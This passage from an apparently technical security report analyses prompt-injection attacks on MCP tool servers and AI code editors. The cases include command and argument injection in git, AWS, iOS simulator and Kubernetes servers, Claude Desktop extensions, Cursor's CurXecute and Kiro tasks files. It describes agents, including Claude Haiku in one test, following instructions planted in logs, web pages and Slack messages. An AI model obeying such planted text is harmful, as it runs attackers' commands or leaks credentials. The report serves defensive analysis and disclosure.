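Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this flaw as a case study in *My Credentials, Please*. They put a file of fake credentials outside the repository, had the server add it, and then asked the server to compare versions. They counted the attack as a success only if the fake credentials appeared in the server's reply. Their method then repeats the same calls in a sandbox that allows access to the repository and little else, to confirm that normal use still works and the credentials stay hidden. The tests assume that the agent makes the tool calls, so they provide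 evidence about the server and sandboxes, but not about whether planted text would lead an agent to make those calls.

The second flaw, from October 2026, again bypassed the repository limit. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a folder inside the permitted repository could contain a small file pointing to a different repository elsewhere. Tool calls on that folder would then read and change the other repository. Developers normally use such pointer files to keep several working copies of one project. The December check followed symbolic links, which the operating system resolves, but only git follows this kind of pointer. Version 2026.10.28 fixes the flaw.

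The server's developers had to repair its boundary first for the repository's location, then for the files inside a request, and then for git's own pointers. That list may not be complete. A sandbox that exposes only one project would have contained the damage in each case, because it does not depend on the developers anticipating every route.

### The same tools in an independent server

A common design mistake in other developers' MCP git servers is to build a command line from the arguments. The git-mcp-server by cyanheads did this until version 2.1.5, released around the start of July 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53107* classifies the flaw as command injection, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5.

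Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) describes a test that shows how this flaw differs from Anthropic's option flaw. The researcher asked the agent in Cursor to create a repository and supplied a branch name with a shell command hidden in it. Git rejected the name as invalid, but the shell had already run the hidden command, because a shell processes the whole line before git starts. No check inside git could have prevented this, and the attacker could run code without a second tool.

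The evidence that planted text can lead to an exploit is also better here than for Cyata's flaws. The official record lists "indirect prompt injection when asked to read git logs" as a way to exploit the server, and the advisory includes steps in which the agent reads the instructions in a commit message. An attacker could realistically plant text there, since anyone who contributes to a project can write a commit message. In the test with a typed request, Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call unless its automatic mode was on.

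In September 2026, the same independent server also turned out to have an argument injection flaw, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) lists with a score of 8.7.

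## How did ordinary tool arguments become shell commands?

The independent git server could run hidden commands because it pasted a branch name into a line of text and passed the whole line to a shell. Other tool servers had the same flaw. The security company Snyk lists it in a server for GitHub task boards and in a starter package for writing new servers. A server for managing Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, also had it.

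Three cases from 2025 differ in how much of the command the model supplied. The model filled in a few small values in ios-simulator-mcp, a web address in Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude Desktop, and the entire command in aws-mcp-server.

### One line of text or a list of values

To count the words in the file "salt & pepper", a server can give a shell one line of text, `wc -w salt & pepper`, in which `wc` is the counting program. Nothing in that line marks which part the developer wrote and which part the model supplied, so the shell treats `&` as an operator and tries to run `pepper` as a separate command. The server can instead give the operating system a list containing the program's name and two separate values, `-w` and `salt & pepper`, so that no shell reads the file name.

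Quotation marks around the file name are not enough to make the command safe, because the name can contain a quotation mark, which ends the quoted part early. The developer also has to escape the name, which means marking its special characters so that the interpreter treats them as plain text. This can work, but the developer has to know every special character and remember to escape every value.

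In Node.js, which runs many tool servers written in JavaScript, the `exec` function starts a shell and runs a command in it, while `execFile` starts the program directly by default, according to the documentation of Deno, a similar system. An old version of the Node.js manual already warned developers never to pass unsanitised user input to `exec`. Developers probably keep using it because they can copy a working command from a terminal and replace one word with a variable.

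CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its *Secure by Design Alert* with the FBI after attackers used command injection flaws to break into network devices. The alert calls command injection preventable and recommends functions that keep a command separate from its arguments. But an attacker can still pass harmful options as arguments, as the git server's option flaw showed. *Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js* gives the example of `find`, a file search program whose options can read and write files even without a shell.

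### A tap on a simulated iPhone

The ios-simulator-mcp server lets an agent operate the iPhone simulator, a Mac program that developers use to test apps. Its tool for tapping the screen takes the horizontal and vertical position of the tap, the length of the press and the ID of the simulated device. The server inserted all four into a command line for `idb`, a program that controls simulators, and ran the line with `exec`. CIRCL's *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025) reproduces the code behind this flaw, CVE-2025-52573.

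The developer seems to have assumed that values describing a tap would be harmless. The advisory, by the security researcher Liran Tal, lists all four as ways to inject a command. Tal's longer post, Node.js Security's *Critical Command Injection Flaw in iOS Simulator MCP Server Exposes Development Environments*, says the coordinates could carry a command only "if the validation is bypassed". The coordinates did reach a shell, but the server declared them as numbers, and a number can't contain the punctuation that starts a second command.

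The press duration was the clearest injection point. The developer had declared it as text rather than a number, and the server inserted whatever it received into the shell command. The device ID was also text, but it first went through another function, and Tal leaves open whether that function made it safe.

The evidence is in the lowest grade. Tal traced the values through the code and wrote out what a shell would do with harmful ones, but does not describe an agent reading planted text or a test against this server. The screenshot in the advisory comes from another experiment, which Snyk's *Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection* describes. For that experiment, Tal wrote a deliberately vulnerable server for looking up JavaScript packages, then typed a request directly into Cursor that led the server to create an empty file.

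NVD's official record, *CVE-2025-52573 Detail*, also mentions a program called `ps`, which the tapping tool doesn't use. The mention looks like a leftover from an advisory about another server.

An attack through planted text is still plausible, because an agent that tests an app has to look at what the app displays, which can include messages or web pages written by strangers. Nobody seems to have tried such an attack here.

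GitLab's *CVE-2025-52573* (2025) gives the flaw a medium score of 6.0. That score is based on an attacker who could damage data but not read any, which makes little sense for a flaw that lets an attacker run any command. Tal's post warns that attackers could steal source code and the certificates developers use to sign their apps. Counting stolen data would raise the score only to 6.7, because the rating is also based on a difficult attack by someone who already has an account on the computer.

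Version 1.3.3 fixed the flaw in June 2025. According to the project's own account in Glama's *Security Policy*, eight tools had built commands in the same unsafe way, and the developer changed them to use `execFile` with a list of values and added input validation. Wiz's *CVE-2025-52573*, an AI-generated summary, adds that the new version requires device IDs and durations to match a fixed pattern and marks where the options end. Marking the end of the options would guard against argument injection, and Tal recommends it in an advisory about another server, OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025).

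### A web address inside a script

The next case involves the interpreter for AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac applications. A script can make Chrome open a page or Notes save a note, and it can also run shell commands.

Anthropic published three extensions that let Claude Desktop control Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. An extension is an MCP server in a package that users install with one click. Together, the three had over 350,000 downloads. The security company Koi found the same flaw in all of them and reported it to Anthropic on 3 July 2025.

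Koi's post shows how the Chrome extension built its script. The server took the address from the tool call and, without escaping or checking it, put it between quotation marks in a line of AppleScript that told Chrome to open it. If the address contained a quotation mark, AppleScript took that as the end of the address and interpreted what followed as more of the script. An attacker could use the rest of the address to run a shell command.

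The developers had assumed that the quotation marks would keep the address separate from the script. Apple advises developers to quote any variable they insert in scripts that run shell commands. But the Chrome extension's script was only supposed to open a page. A developer checking it for unsafe shell commands would have found none, because the command arrived inside the address.

In Koi's example, a user asks Claude where to play "paddle" in Brooklyn. Claude searches the web and reads a page that an attacker controls. The page contains instructions for Claude to open an address in Chrome to show the user a map of the courts, and that address contains the attack. The attacker's site could detect Claude and show ordinary visitors a different page, so a user who checked the page later might find nothing wrong.

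The instruction is well chosen because opening a map is a reasonable way to answer the question, so the model doesn't have to abandon the user's task, as it would if a page about sports courts told it to edit a settings file. However, the attack requires the model to copy a very strange address exactly. The model might detect the odd ending or tidy it up, and a user might notice it if Claude Desktop asks them to approve the call.

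Koi presents the Brooklyn search as an example scenario and does not report running it. Its proofs of concept, one for each extension, ran a shell command that created a file on the computer, which proves that the extensions could run commands. Koi doesn't say whether Claude made the tool calls or the researchers sent them directly, so the evidence belongs in either the lowest or the middle grade. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* accurately describes the web route as a possibility, although its headline sounds more definite.

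Anthropic confirmed the flaws as high severity, with a score of 8.9. The score was presumably high in part because the extensions, unlike Chrome's, ran without a sandbox. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reports that the security firm LayerX later criticised the same lack of a sandbox in a case that began with a calendar event. Koi writes that the extensions had "full system permissions", but a server normally has only the permissions of the user who runs it.

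Anthropic released partial fixes in July and August 2025 and the full fix in version 0.1.9 on 28 August. That version escapes each value before inserting it into the script, so a quotation mark in an address stays part of the address. Koi checked the fix on 19 September and published its account on 5 November.

Anthropic's repair still builds a script from text, which is riskier than passing values separately. The developers of OpenInTerminal, another Mac tool, had escaped a list of special characters by hand, but file names could still get past the escaping. They then switched to sending each value as a separate argument, as Sonar describes. Anthropic's task was easier because only the quotation mark and the backslash need escaping inside quoted AppleScript text, whereas OpenInTerminal was escaping text for a shell, which has many special characters. The repair is probably sound as long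 as Anthropic applies it to every value, including those in tools it adds later.

### An AWS command with something added

AWS is Amazon's cloud computing service, and many developers manage it by typing commands for a program called `aws`. The aws-mcp-server project, which is independent of Amazon, lets an agent run these commands for them. Its main tool takes the full command as a single argument.

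The server checked the command before running it. hackyboiz's *[하루한줄] CVE-2025-5277* (2025), a Korean analysis of the flaw, reproduces the function that performed the check. The function required the first word to be "aws", followed by at least one more word. It then compared the start of the line with four forbidden commands, including the one that deletes a database.

All of these checks applied to the start of the line. The developer had assumed that a line starting with an AWS command contained no other command, but a shell accepts several commands on one line. An attacker could leave the AWS command unchanged and add another after it.

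Raul Onitza-Klugman of Snyk found the flaw, and Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes two tests. In the first, a researcher sent the server a bad value through a debugging tool, with no model involved, and the server ran the added command. The second went through an agent:

1. The researchers put an encoded instruction in a comment in a Python file, inside a repository that an attacker might publish.
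2. A developer opened the repository in Cursor and mentioned that file by name in a request, which put its contents into the model's input.
3. The model decoded the instruction, which told it to add something to every AWS command it sent.
4. The developer asked for a list of the company's storage folders on AWS, an ordinary request.
5. Cursor showed the tool call and asked for approval. The call began with the right command, and the developer accepted it.
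6. The server ran the AWS command and then the added one, which was harmless and only printed the user's name.

Snyk published a video of the whole chain, the only strictly end-to-end demonstration among the three cases.

The user wanted an AWS command, and the model sent one with an addition. The planted text therefore didn't have to make the model use a tool the user hadn't asked for. This makes the approval step much weaker than it sounds, because the user was expecting an almost identical request.

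Snyk reports that the attack worked only if the developer mentioned the poisoned file directly. Copying the repository to the computer or making a vague request about the project was not enough. Snyk argues that a developer could easily mention the file when they want to change it, which seems right, although an attacker can't know which of 50 files that will be. Snyk doesn't give a success rate or name the model in Cursor, so the test shows that the chain could work in 2025 but not how often.

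The code Snyk printed doesn't explain its test result. That code splits the line into separate words and starts the `aws` program directly, which is the safe method, so `aws` would have received the added command as a few meaningless extra words. But the test returned the added command's output, so a shell must have run somewhere. Snyk may have printed code that already included part of the repair, or left out the part that used a shell. hackyboiz wrongly blames the direct method for letting a shell interpret the line. A developer who believed this might remove the protection against the attack.

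GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) lists scores for the AWS flaw of 9.6 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 9.4 under version 4.0. The iPhone simulator flaw scored 6.0 under version 3.1, although both flaws let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer. Snyk, which scored the AWS flaw, assumed an easy attack over a network by somebody with no account. That assumption fits planted text better, and it would suit the simulator flaw too. The AWS flaw can still do more harm in one respect, because the server also has access to the user's cloud account, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out.

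Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025, and two days later the developer had partly fixed it. Snyk then pointed out some remaining vulnerable code, which the developer also fixed. According to the official record, version 1.3.0 is the first safe version.

The developer also forbade many more commands and blocked some patterns, such as the use of an administrator's profile. The patterns that hackyboiz prints usefully restrict what an agent may do in AWS, but none of them checks for the punctuation that separates shell commands, so they would not have stopped Snyk's attack.

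The project later removed this filtering. Glama's *Security Architecture* reproduces the project's reasons, including that chained commands had bypassed the filters and that attackers can get around pattern matching. The server now relies on the permissions the user sets in AWS and on a sandbox or container. This change is sensible because AWS enforces its permissions however the command is written. But the server needs network access and the user's credentials, so a sandbox protects the computer's files better than it protects the cloud account.

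The same document assumes that whoever uses the server is the trusted person who set it up. In Snyk's demonstration the user was that trusted developer, but part of the command still came from a stranger.

In March 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another command injection flaw in this server, with no patch available, and in April it disclosed a second. The developer had rejected the report in December 2025.

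### Would checking the type have helped?

A server can reject values that don't match the types in a tool's schema. In these cases, that check stopped an attack only where the schema required a number. Koi does not list the types that the Claude extensions declared, but addresses, messages and notes can only be text.

| Argument | Declared type | Did the type block a command? | Would a stricter format have blocked it? |
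|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | number | yes | not needed |
| Press duration | text | no | yes, by requiring a number |
| Simulator's device ID | text | no | yes, by requiring the standard pattern of digits, letters and hyphens |
| Address to open in Chrome | text | no | yes, by encoding quotation marks, as web addresses normally do |
| Message or note | text | no | no |
| AWS command | text | no | not reliably |

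The press duration vulnerability was the most avoidable one in the table. If the developer had declared the duration as a number, like the coordinates beside it, the server would have rejected any value containing a command. Tal also suggests accepting only durations from 0 to 60 seconds.

Messages and notes are harder to validate. Mia might want to save a note containing a quotation mark or a recipe for "salt & pepper" squid, and a server that refused such text would be annoying to use. The simulator server's typing tool has the same problem, since people test apps by typing all sorts of text into them. No rule about content can separate good values from bad ones for these arguments, so the server has to accept the text and make sure that no interpreter treats it as code.

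The AWS tool's argument was meant to be a command. The type check could confirm only that the argument was text, so any command would pass. The developer could have required separate arguments for the AWS service, the action and its settings, but the tool would have been clumsier to use. Splitting the command into words and starting `aws` directly keeps the tool flexible and prevents a second program from running, but the model can still run any AWS command that the user's account permits.

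## Why did one Kubernetes tool server need repeated fixes?

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of computers, called a cluster, and restarts or moves the programs when something fails. Each program runs in a container, and Kubernetes manages containers in small groups called pods.

Operators usually manage a Kubernetes cluster by typing `kubectl` commands. The open-source project mcp-server-kubernetes lets an agent run these commands for them. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package* lists six security advisories for the project from 2025 and 2026. In tests of three of these flaws, researchers planted instructions in a program's log.

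The server needed repeated fixes because several programs, one after another, interpreted the values that the model supplied. The first fix removed the shell on the operator's computer, but a second shell remained inside the containers. After the developers removed that one, `kubectl` still accepted dangerous options.

### How a stranger's words get into a log

Suppose Mia's recipe website now runs on Kubernetes. Whenever a search finds nothing, the site writes the search text to its log so she can see which recipes people want. Anyone can type instructions for an agent into the search box. If Mia asks her agent why searches are failing, it reads the log, and those instructions end up in the model's input.

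Logs also suit an attacker because operators mostly read them when something has gone wrong, and expect the agent to suggest commands that might help. An instruction to run a command therefore looks less out of place in a log than on, say, a page about sports courts.

### A shell on the operator's computer

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53355, was a command injection like the one in the iPhone simulator server, and it affected several tools. One of them changes how many copies of a program the cluster runs. Its arguments include a namespace, a named section of the cluster, and the shell would run any command hidden in that name.

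GCVE's *GHSA-GJV4-GHM7-Q58Q* (2025) describes three tests, which happen to match the three grades of evidence. In the first, the researcher sent a bad value through a debugging tool, with no model involved. In the second, the researcher typed a request that contained the bad value into a code editor with an agent. The third used a log:

1. The researcher started a small test cluster and ran a container in it whose only job was to write instructions to its log.
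2. The researcher asked the agent for that container's log, an innocent request.
3. The model read the log and then called the tool for changing the number of copies, which nobody had asked for. The namespace in the call contained a harmless shell command.
4. The server ran the command, which created a file on the researcher's computer.

This was an end-to-end demonstration, but the advisory doesn't name the editor or the model, or give a success rate. It lists running the second tool as a separate step, which suggests the user had to approve the call. An attentive user might well have refused, because an agent asked to read a log has no reason to change how many copies of a program are running.

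The harm was to the computer running the server, usually the operator's own. The cluster can also be at risk, because `kubectl` keeps the operator's credentials in a settings file on that computer.

The advisory recommended the usual fix, which is to run `kubectl` directly and pass its arguments as a list. Version 2.5.0 made this change in July 2025, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53355*. Checking the namespace's format would also have blocked the test, because Kubernetes allows only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens in namespace names.

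### A shell inside a container

The July repair changed how the server started programs on the operator's computer. It did not affect the `exec_in_pod` tool, because that tool sends its command to Kubernetes, which runs it inside a container rather than on the operator's computer.

The `exec_in_pod` tool accepted a command either as a list of separate values or as a single piece of text. Kubernetes runs a list directly, without a shell. When the model supplied text, the server itself added a shell to interpret it, as the code in Corgea's *mcp-server-kubernetes has potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool* shows. This flaw, CVE-2025-66404, was disclosed in December 2025.

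This is a slightly odd case of command injection because the model was supposed to supply a command, whereas in the scaling tool it was supposed to supply a name and supplied a command instead. The advisory says its test ran more than the "intended command", but the researcher had typed the whole command, and nothing in the tool's purpose ruled out the extra part. The more serious problem was that text in a log could determine which command the agent ran.

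The advisory includes a log test much like the one from July, with a file created inside a second container. Its wording is less certain, since it says the model "may" call the tool after reading the log, but it then cites the new file as confirmation that the call happened. It again doesn't name the model.

The container's isolation protects the operator's computer in this case, but an attacker can still read secrets, change the container's state and install a backdoor, according to Corgea's page. The attacker also isn't limited to the container whose log holds the injected text, because the agent uses the operator's permissions. A sentence in the log of Mia's search page could lead the agent to run a command in the container that holds her customers' addresses.

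Version 2.9.8 removed the option of supplying a command as a single string. The repaired code in Glama's *exec_in_pod* accepts only a list of strings and passes it on without a shell. Operators can no longer chain commands in one call, but this is a small inconvenience when an agent can make several calls.

The repair does not restrict which program the list may name. If planted text leads the model to request a harmful program that is already in the container, the tool will still run it, because its purpose is to run programs there. The only real protection is to limit what the operator's account may do in the cluster or to leave the tool out.

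### Options without a shell

By 2026 nearly every tool in the server passed separate values to `kubectl`. The exception was `port_forward`, which opens a connection to a program inside the cluster. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-39884*, `port_forward` built the command as text and split it at every space. An attacker could have put a space in a value to add an option to the command, and used that option to expose a private service to the network. Version 3.5.0 fixed the flaw.

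Exploiting CVE-2026-47250, disclosed in June 2026, didn't require a space. The server's `kubectl_generic` tool, which handles commands that the other tools don't cover, took options from the model and passed them to `kubectl` without checking which ones they were. CIRCL's *GHSA-6MX4-4H42-R8VH* (2026) reproduces the code, which starts `kubectl` directly, as the July 2025 advisory had recommended.

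The third flaw was an option problem that removing the shell had left open, and its official classification is argument injection. It differs slightly from the flaw in Anthropic's git server, where a value meant to name a version acted as an option, because the Kubernetes server allowed the model to supply options. Glama's *kubectl_generic*, a listing for a copy of the project, describes a tool that runs any `kubectl` command with any options. The developers had built this feature on purpose but hadn't considered what the most dangerous options could do.

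One such option changes the address that `kubectl` contacts. Normally `kubectl` sends each request to the operator's cluster, together with a token that the cluster accepts as proof of identity. If the address belongs to an attacker, the attacker receives the token.

`kubectl` doesn't send the token over an unencrypted connection, and it normally checks the certificate of the computer it contacts. The attack in the advisory therefore uses a second option to turn off the certificate check. Both options are ordinarily used to debug test clusters, which, according to the advisory, makes the planted instruction look plausible. An operator asked to approve the call might well take it for a reasonable attempt to fix a connection problem.

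The attacker can then use the token from another computer, with all the permissions of the operator's account. The attack doesn't have to change anything on the operator's computer or in any container, and the operator may see only a failed command. Some tokens expire within an hour, while others work until somebody revokes them. Operators who authenticate with a certificate instead of a token would not lose their private key this way, because `kubectl` never sends it.

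### The test with Claude Haiku

The June advisory reports two tests. In the first, a script sent the harmful tool call directly to the server, and a made-up token reached a stand-in for the attacker's computer. This test involved no model and no planted text, so it belongs in the lowest grade of evidence, although the advisory calls it "end-to-end".

In the second, fully end-to-end test, the researcher planted an instruction in the log of a program running on a live test cluster. An agent running Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, read the log and followed the instruction, which led to the theft of the token.

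This result is good evidence that the chain can work, and it is more specific than the 2025 log tests because the advisory names the model family. But the advisory gives this test only one sentence, while it describes the test without a model in full. It doesn't give the version of Haiku or the number of attempts and successes, so we can't tell how often the model follows injected text.

The test also doesn't show how other models would respond. Larger models are often better at ignoring injected text, but no one has reported trying one here. Haiku was still a sensible choice because logs are long, which gives operators a good reason to use a cheap model to read them.

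The agent called Haiku through Anthropic's API, so it was probably a script written for the test rather than a product such as Claude Desktop. The advisory doesn't mention whether a person had to approve the tool calls. If no approval was required, the result applies mainly to agents that run unattended.

All of these tests also leave out the first step of Mia's example, in which an outsider gets text into the log through an ordinary application. In both 2025 tests, the researchers ran a container that printed the instructions. The attacker in the June advisory already has some access, such as a developer who is allowed to run programs on the cluster but not to administer it. That attacker could use the token to gain more permissions.

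An outsider would find this attack harder to carry out. The advisory's example uses a complete log line in a structured format that many programs use, but text from a search box would normally fill only one field of such a line, and the application might shorten it or change its punctuation. The operator's agent would also have to read that part of the log before newer entries pushed it out of view. The attack is still possible, and an outsider can try many times with little effort.

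### The same theft through another argument

The advisory lists 3.7.0 as the first version safe from CVE-2026-47250. About a month later, VulnCheck's *MCP Server Kubernetes &lt; 3.9.0 Argument Injection via kubectl Structured Tools* described a way to steal the same token through different tools.

By then the server had a function that checked for dangerous options, which the developers probably added in 3.7.0. George Chen found a way around it through the tools for viewing, describing and deleting resources in the cluster. These tools don't need the model to write options. They take the type and name of a resource, such as a pod called "recipes", and put each into the command as a separate value. If the name began with a dash, `kubectl` treated it as an option, and the function missed it.

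This flaw, CVE-2026-61459, closely resembles the one in the git server, and the same check for a leading dash would have prevented it without a list of dangerous options. OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026) lists 3.7.0 and 3.8.0 among the affected versions and 3.9.0 as the fix, so an operator who updated promptly in June was still exposed to the same theft.

The server has settings that limit the agent to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a chosen list. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), these settings removed the other tools from the list sent to the host application, but the server still ran them if a call arrived. Planted text can name a hidden tool, although some host applications may refuse to pass on a call to a tool they were never offered. Version 3.6.0 made the server enforce the settings. Even when enforced, read-only mode would presumably not have stopped Chen's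 attack, because viewing a pod counts as reading.

A network rule would have been more reliable. If the operator's firewall or sandbox lets the server connect only to the real cluster, `kubectl` can't send the token anywhere else, whichever argument contains the attacker's address.

### Why do the scores differ so much?

The scores for the first three flaws come from GitLab, in *CVE-2025-53355* (2025), *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) and *CVE-2026-47250* (2026). The fourth score comes from *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), an advisory by California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC.

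| Flaw | Where the harm fell | First fixed version | Score, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53355 | the operator's computer | 2.5.0 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-66404 | a container | 2.9.8 | 6.4 |
| CVE-2026-47250 | the cluster, through a stolen token | 3.7.0 | 6.1 |
| CVE-2026-61459 | the cluster, through a stolen token | 3.9.0 | 9.8 |

The container flaw scores lower than the first flaw only because its rating is based on an attacker who already has high privileges, which is a poor match for an attack through planted log text. Both flaws are rated as equally damaging, so the lower score does not reflect the container's isolation.

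The last two rows describe the same theft. The 6.1 score includes the loss of the token as a loss of secrets, but not what the attacker can do with it afterwards. Including the programs and data that the attacker could then change or delete would raise the score to 8.3. The 9.8 score is based on an easy attack that involves no user, and Cal-CSIC writes about servers that are "exposed externally", where an attacker can send requests directly. For a server on Mia's laptop that only her own agent can reach, the attacker needs planted text and a model that follows it, and 8.3 is probably more accurate than either published score.

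## How did coding assistants turn a file edit into code execution?

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own file tool, so it can change files without a separate tool server. The model calls this tool as it would call the filesystem server, and planted text can influence the call's arguments in the same way.

Such a tool would be unsafe even with perfect path containment. Suppose Mia opens the folder for her recipe website in a code editor, and the agent can write only inside that folder. Most of the files there are recipes, pictures and code, and changing them does nothing until Mia runs the site. But a few files configure the editor. They can name the program that checks her code for mistakes, the commands to run when she opens the folder, or the tool servers to start. If the agent writes one of these files, the editor may start a program.

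Beber needed the link flaw to reach this kind of settings file through the filesystem server, because the file was outside the allowed folder. In a code editor, some of these files are in the folder the user has opened for the agent to work in.

### A new entry in a list of servers

Cursor lists its tool servers in files called `mcp.json`. One in the user's home folder applies to every project, and a project can also have its own. The entry for a local server includes the command that starts it, so anyone who can add an entry can choose a program for Cursor to run.

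Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes how planted text could add one. Abu works for Aim Labs, a security research team, which called the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). The test used Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. A user connected Cursor to Slack through an ordinary MCP server.
2. An attacker posted a message containing instructions in a public channel.
3. The user asked Cursor to summarise their messages, which put the attacker's message into the model's input.
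4. The model followed the instructions and proposed a new entry for `mcp.json`.
5. Cursor saved the entry to disk while the user was still looking at the proposal, and immediately started the "server" it named. This was a harmless command that created an empty file.

The Slack server worked as intended, fetching the messages the user had asked for. The flaws were in the host application, which started new entries without confirmation and saved proposed changes before the user had accepted them. By the time a user rejected the change, the command had already run.

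This end-to-end demonstration was fairly realistic, because many companies have Slack channels where a lot of people can post. But Abu doesn't name the model or give a success rate. The model also had to add a new tool server, which was quite unrelated to its task of summarising messages that Cursor had already fetched, so a newer model might well refuse. The same weakness would have applied to any server that brings in outside text, and Abu mentions issue trackers, customer support inboxes and search engines.

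According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also started servers from a configuration file without asking, as Cursor did (CVE-2025-61260). It did this at start-up, using entries from a project's own files. An attacker could put an entry there beforehand, so the agent did not have to write anything.

### Editing needed approval, creating did not

The official record of the Cursor flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives a different explanation. Cursor let the agent write files in the project without approval, except when it edited an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, often used for settings). Creating a new dotfile did not require approval. Cursor treated a project's `mcp.json` as a dotfile because it is in a folder called `.cursor`.

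| What the agent does | Did it need approval? | Could the editor start a program as a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a recipe | no | no |
| Edits the project's existing `mcp.json` | yes | yes |
| Creates an `mcp.json` where there was none | no | yes |

Cursor acts on the contents of `mcp.json` however the file got there, so a new file is as dangerous as a changed one. The rule makes sense only as protection for the user's existing settings, since creating a new file doesn't overwrite any. A project that had never used its own tool servers was the easiest target because it had no `mcp.json` yet.

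The file that holds the editor's own settings for a project had the same gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in almost the same words and gives the same fixed version. Both flaws let an attacker run code, but the page lists a severity score of 7.5 for this one, while the official score for CurXecute is 8.6.

The official explanation doesn't quite fit Abu's test. It covers new files in the project, but the test involved the `mcp.json` in the home folder, which probably already existed because the user had added the Slack server. Abu instead blames Cursor for saving the edit before the user answered, a problem missing from the official record. Cursor probably had both problems. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* gives both explanations without noting the difference. The difference matters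 for the fix, because requiring approval only for new files would not have stopped an edit that was saved before the user answered.

The official record classifies CurXecute as both command injection (CWE-78) and inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source (CWE-829). The second label fits better. Command injection is a poor description because the agent wrote a complete command into a file that is supposed to contain commands, and no value broke out of its place in a command line.

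The record's severity score of 8.6 should be 8.5, the figure the US National Vulnerability Database shows for the same ratings. The database's own score is 9.8, which assumes an easy attack by someone without an account. The 8.5 seems closer, because the attacker in the Slack test needed permission to post in a channel and a model that followed the message.

### Version 1.3 or 1.3.9?

Abu reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day for release in version 1.3. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) dates that release to 29 July. Abu gives 1.3 as the fixed version, but the official record lists 1.3.9.

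Cursor's *Changelog* lists nine patches to version 1.3. The last, 1.3.9, is described as "Security fixes". A user's complaint on Cursor's forum, *Chat history erased again!*, includes version details showing that Cursor built 1.3.9 on 1 August 2025, the day Abu's post came out.

So "1.3" was probably the planned release, or shorthand for the whole series. Journalists had little other information at first. French noted in *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* that Cursor had not yet published its advisory. The official record, published on 5 August, lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected.

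The first 1.3 release may have contained part of the fix, such as a confirmation before starting a new server, and 1.3.9 may have closed the gap for newly created files. The changelog is too brief to confirm this. Anyone checking an old installation should treat 1.3.9 as the first fixed version.

### A protected name in different letters

Cursor's protection of these files had another flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* describes a case-sensitive check that compared a file's name with the protected names. Many file systems, including the usual ones on Windows and Mac, ignore case. If the agent asked to write to a protected file but capitalized its name differently, the check didn't match it to a protected name, and the operating system opened the protected file. Version 1.7 fixed this.

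As with the filesystem server's prefix flaw, the developers' code compared file paths as text, but the operating system used its own rules to determine which file a path referred to.

### A task that runs when the folder opens

Kiro is a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a built-in agent. It is based on Microsoft's VS Code editor and inherited its tasks feature. A task is a saved command that a developer can set to run whenever the editor opens the project's folder. For example, a task could start a test copy of a website so that the developer doesn't have to type the command each morning.

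The tasks are stored in a file inside the project. In early versions of Kiro, the agent's file tool could create or change any file in the project without approval, including this one. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, explains how an attacker could use planted text to exploit this and run a command (CVE-2026-10591).

An attack on Mia might begin on Monday, when she asks the agent to look up how to resize pictures and it reads a web page that contains instructions for agents. The agent follows them and saves a new task. Nothing happens before Mia closes the editor, but when she opens the folder on Tuesday, the editor runs the attacker's command with her permissions.

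This delay makes the attack harder to notice than CurXecute. The command runs after Mia's conversation with the agent has ended, so she has no particular reason to connect a problem on Tuesday with a question about pictures on Monday. But the delay also gives her a chance to find the file if she reviews the agent's changes before closing the editor.

Kalendarov and colleagues point out that one successful injection could have several victims. If Mia saves the task to a shared copy of the project, the command may also run for colleagues who have trusted the folder and use Kiro or another editor based on VS Code.

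They include a video of the attack and an example in which a web search led Kiro to write the file. This appears to be an end-to-end demonstration, though again they don't name the model or give a success rate. The "zero-click" in their full title overstates the attack, since the user has to give the agent a task and later open the folder again. AWS also scored it as an attack in which the user takes part. OpenCVE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026) lists AWS's scores as 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0.

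### Why did trusting the folder once not cover this?

The developers of VS Code knew that a project's files could contain commands, so the editor asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. According to Datadog Security Labs, the editor withholds certain features until the user agrees. This protects somebody who downloads a stranger's project and only wants to read the code.

Mia wrote the recipe website herself, so she was right to trust its folder when the editor asked. She based her answer on the files it held then and on being the only person who might change them. But the editor recorded only that she trusted the folder, not what was in it. When the agent added a task months later, the editor treated the new command as something Mia had already accepted. Kalendarov and colleagues call trust a "one-time gate" because later changes to the settings folder caused no further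 warning.

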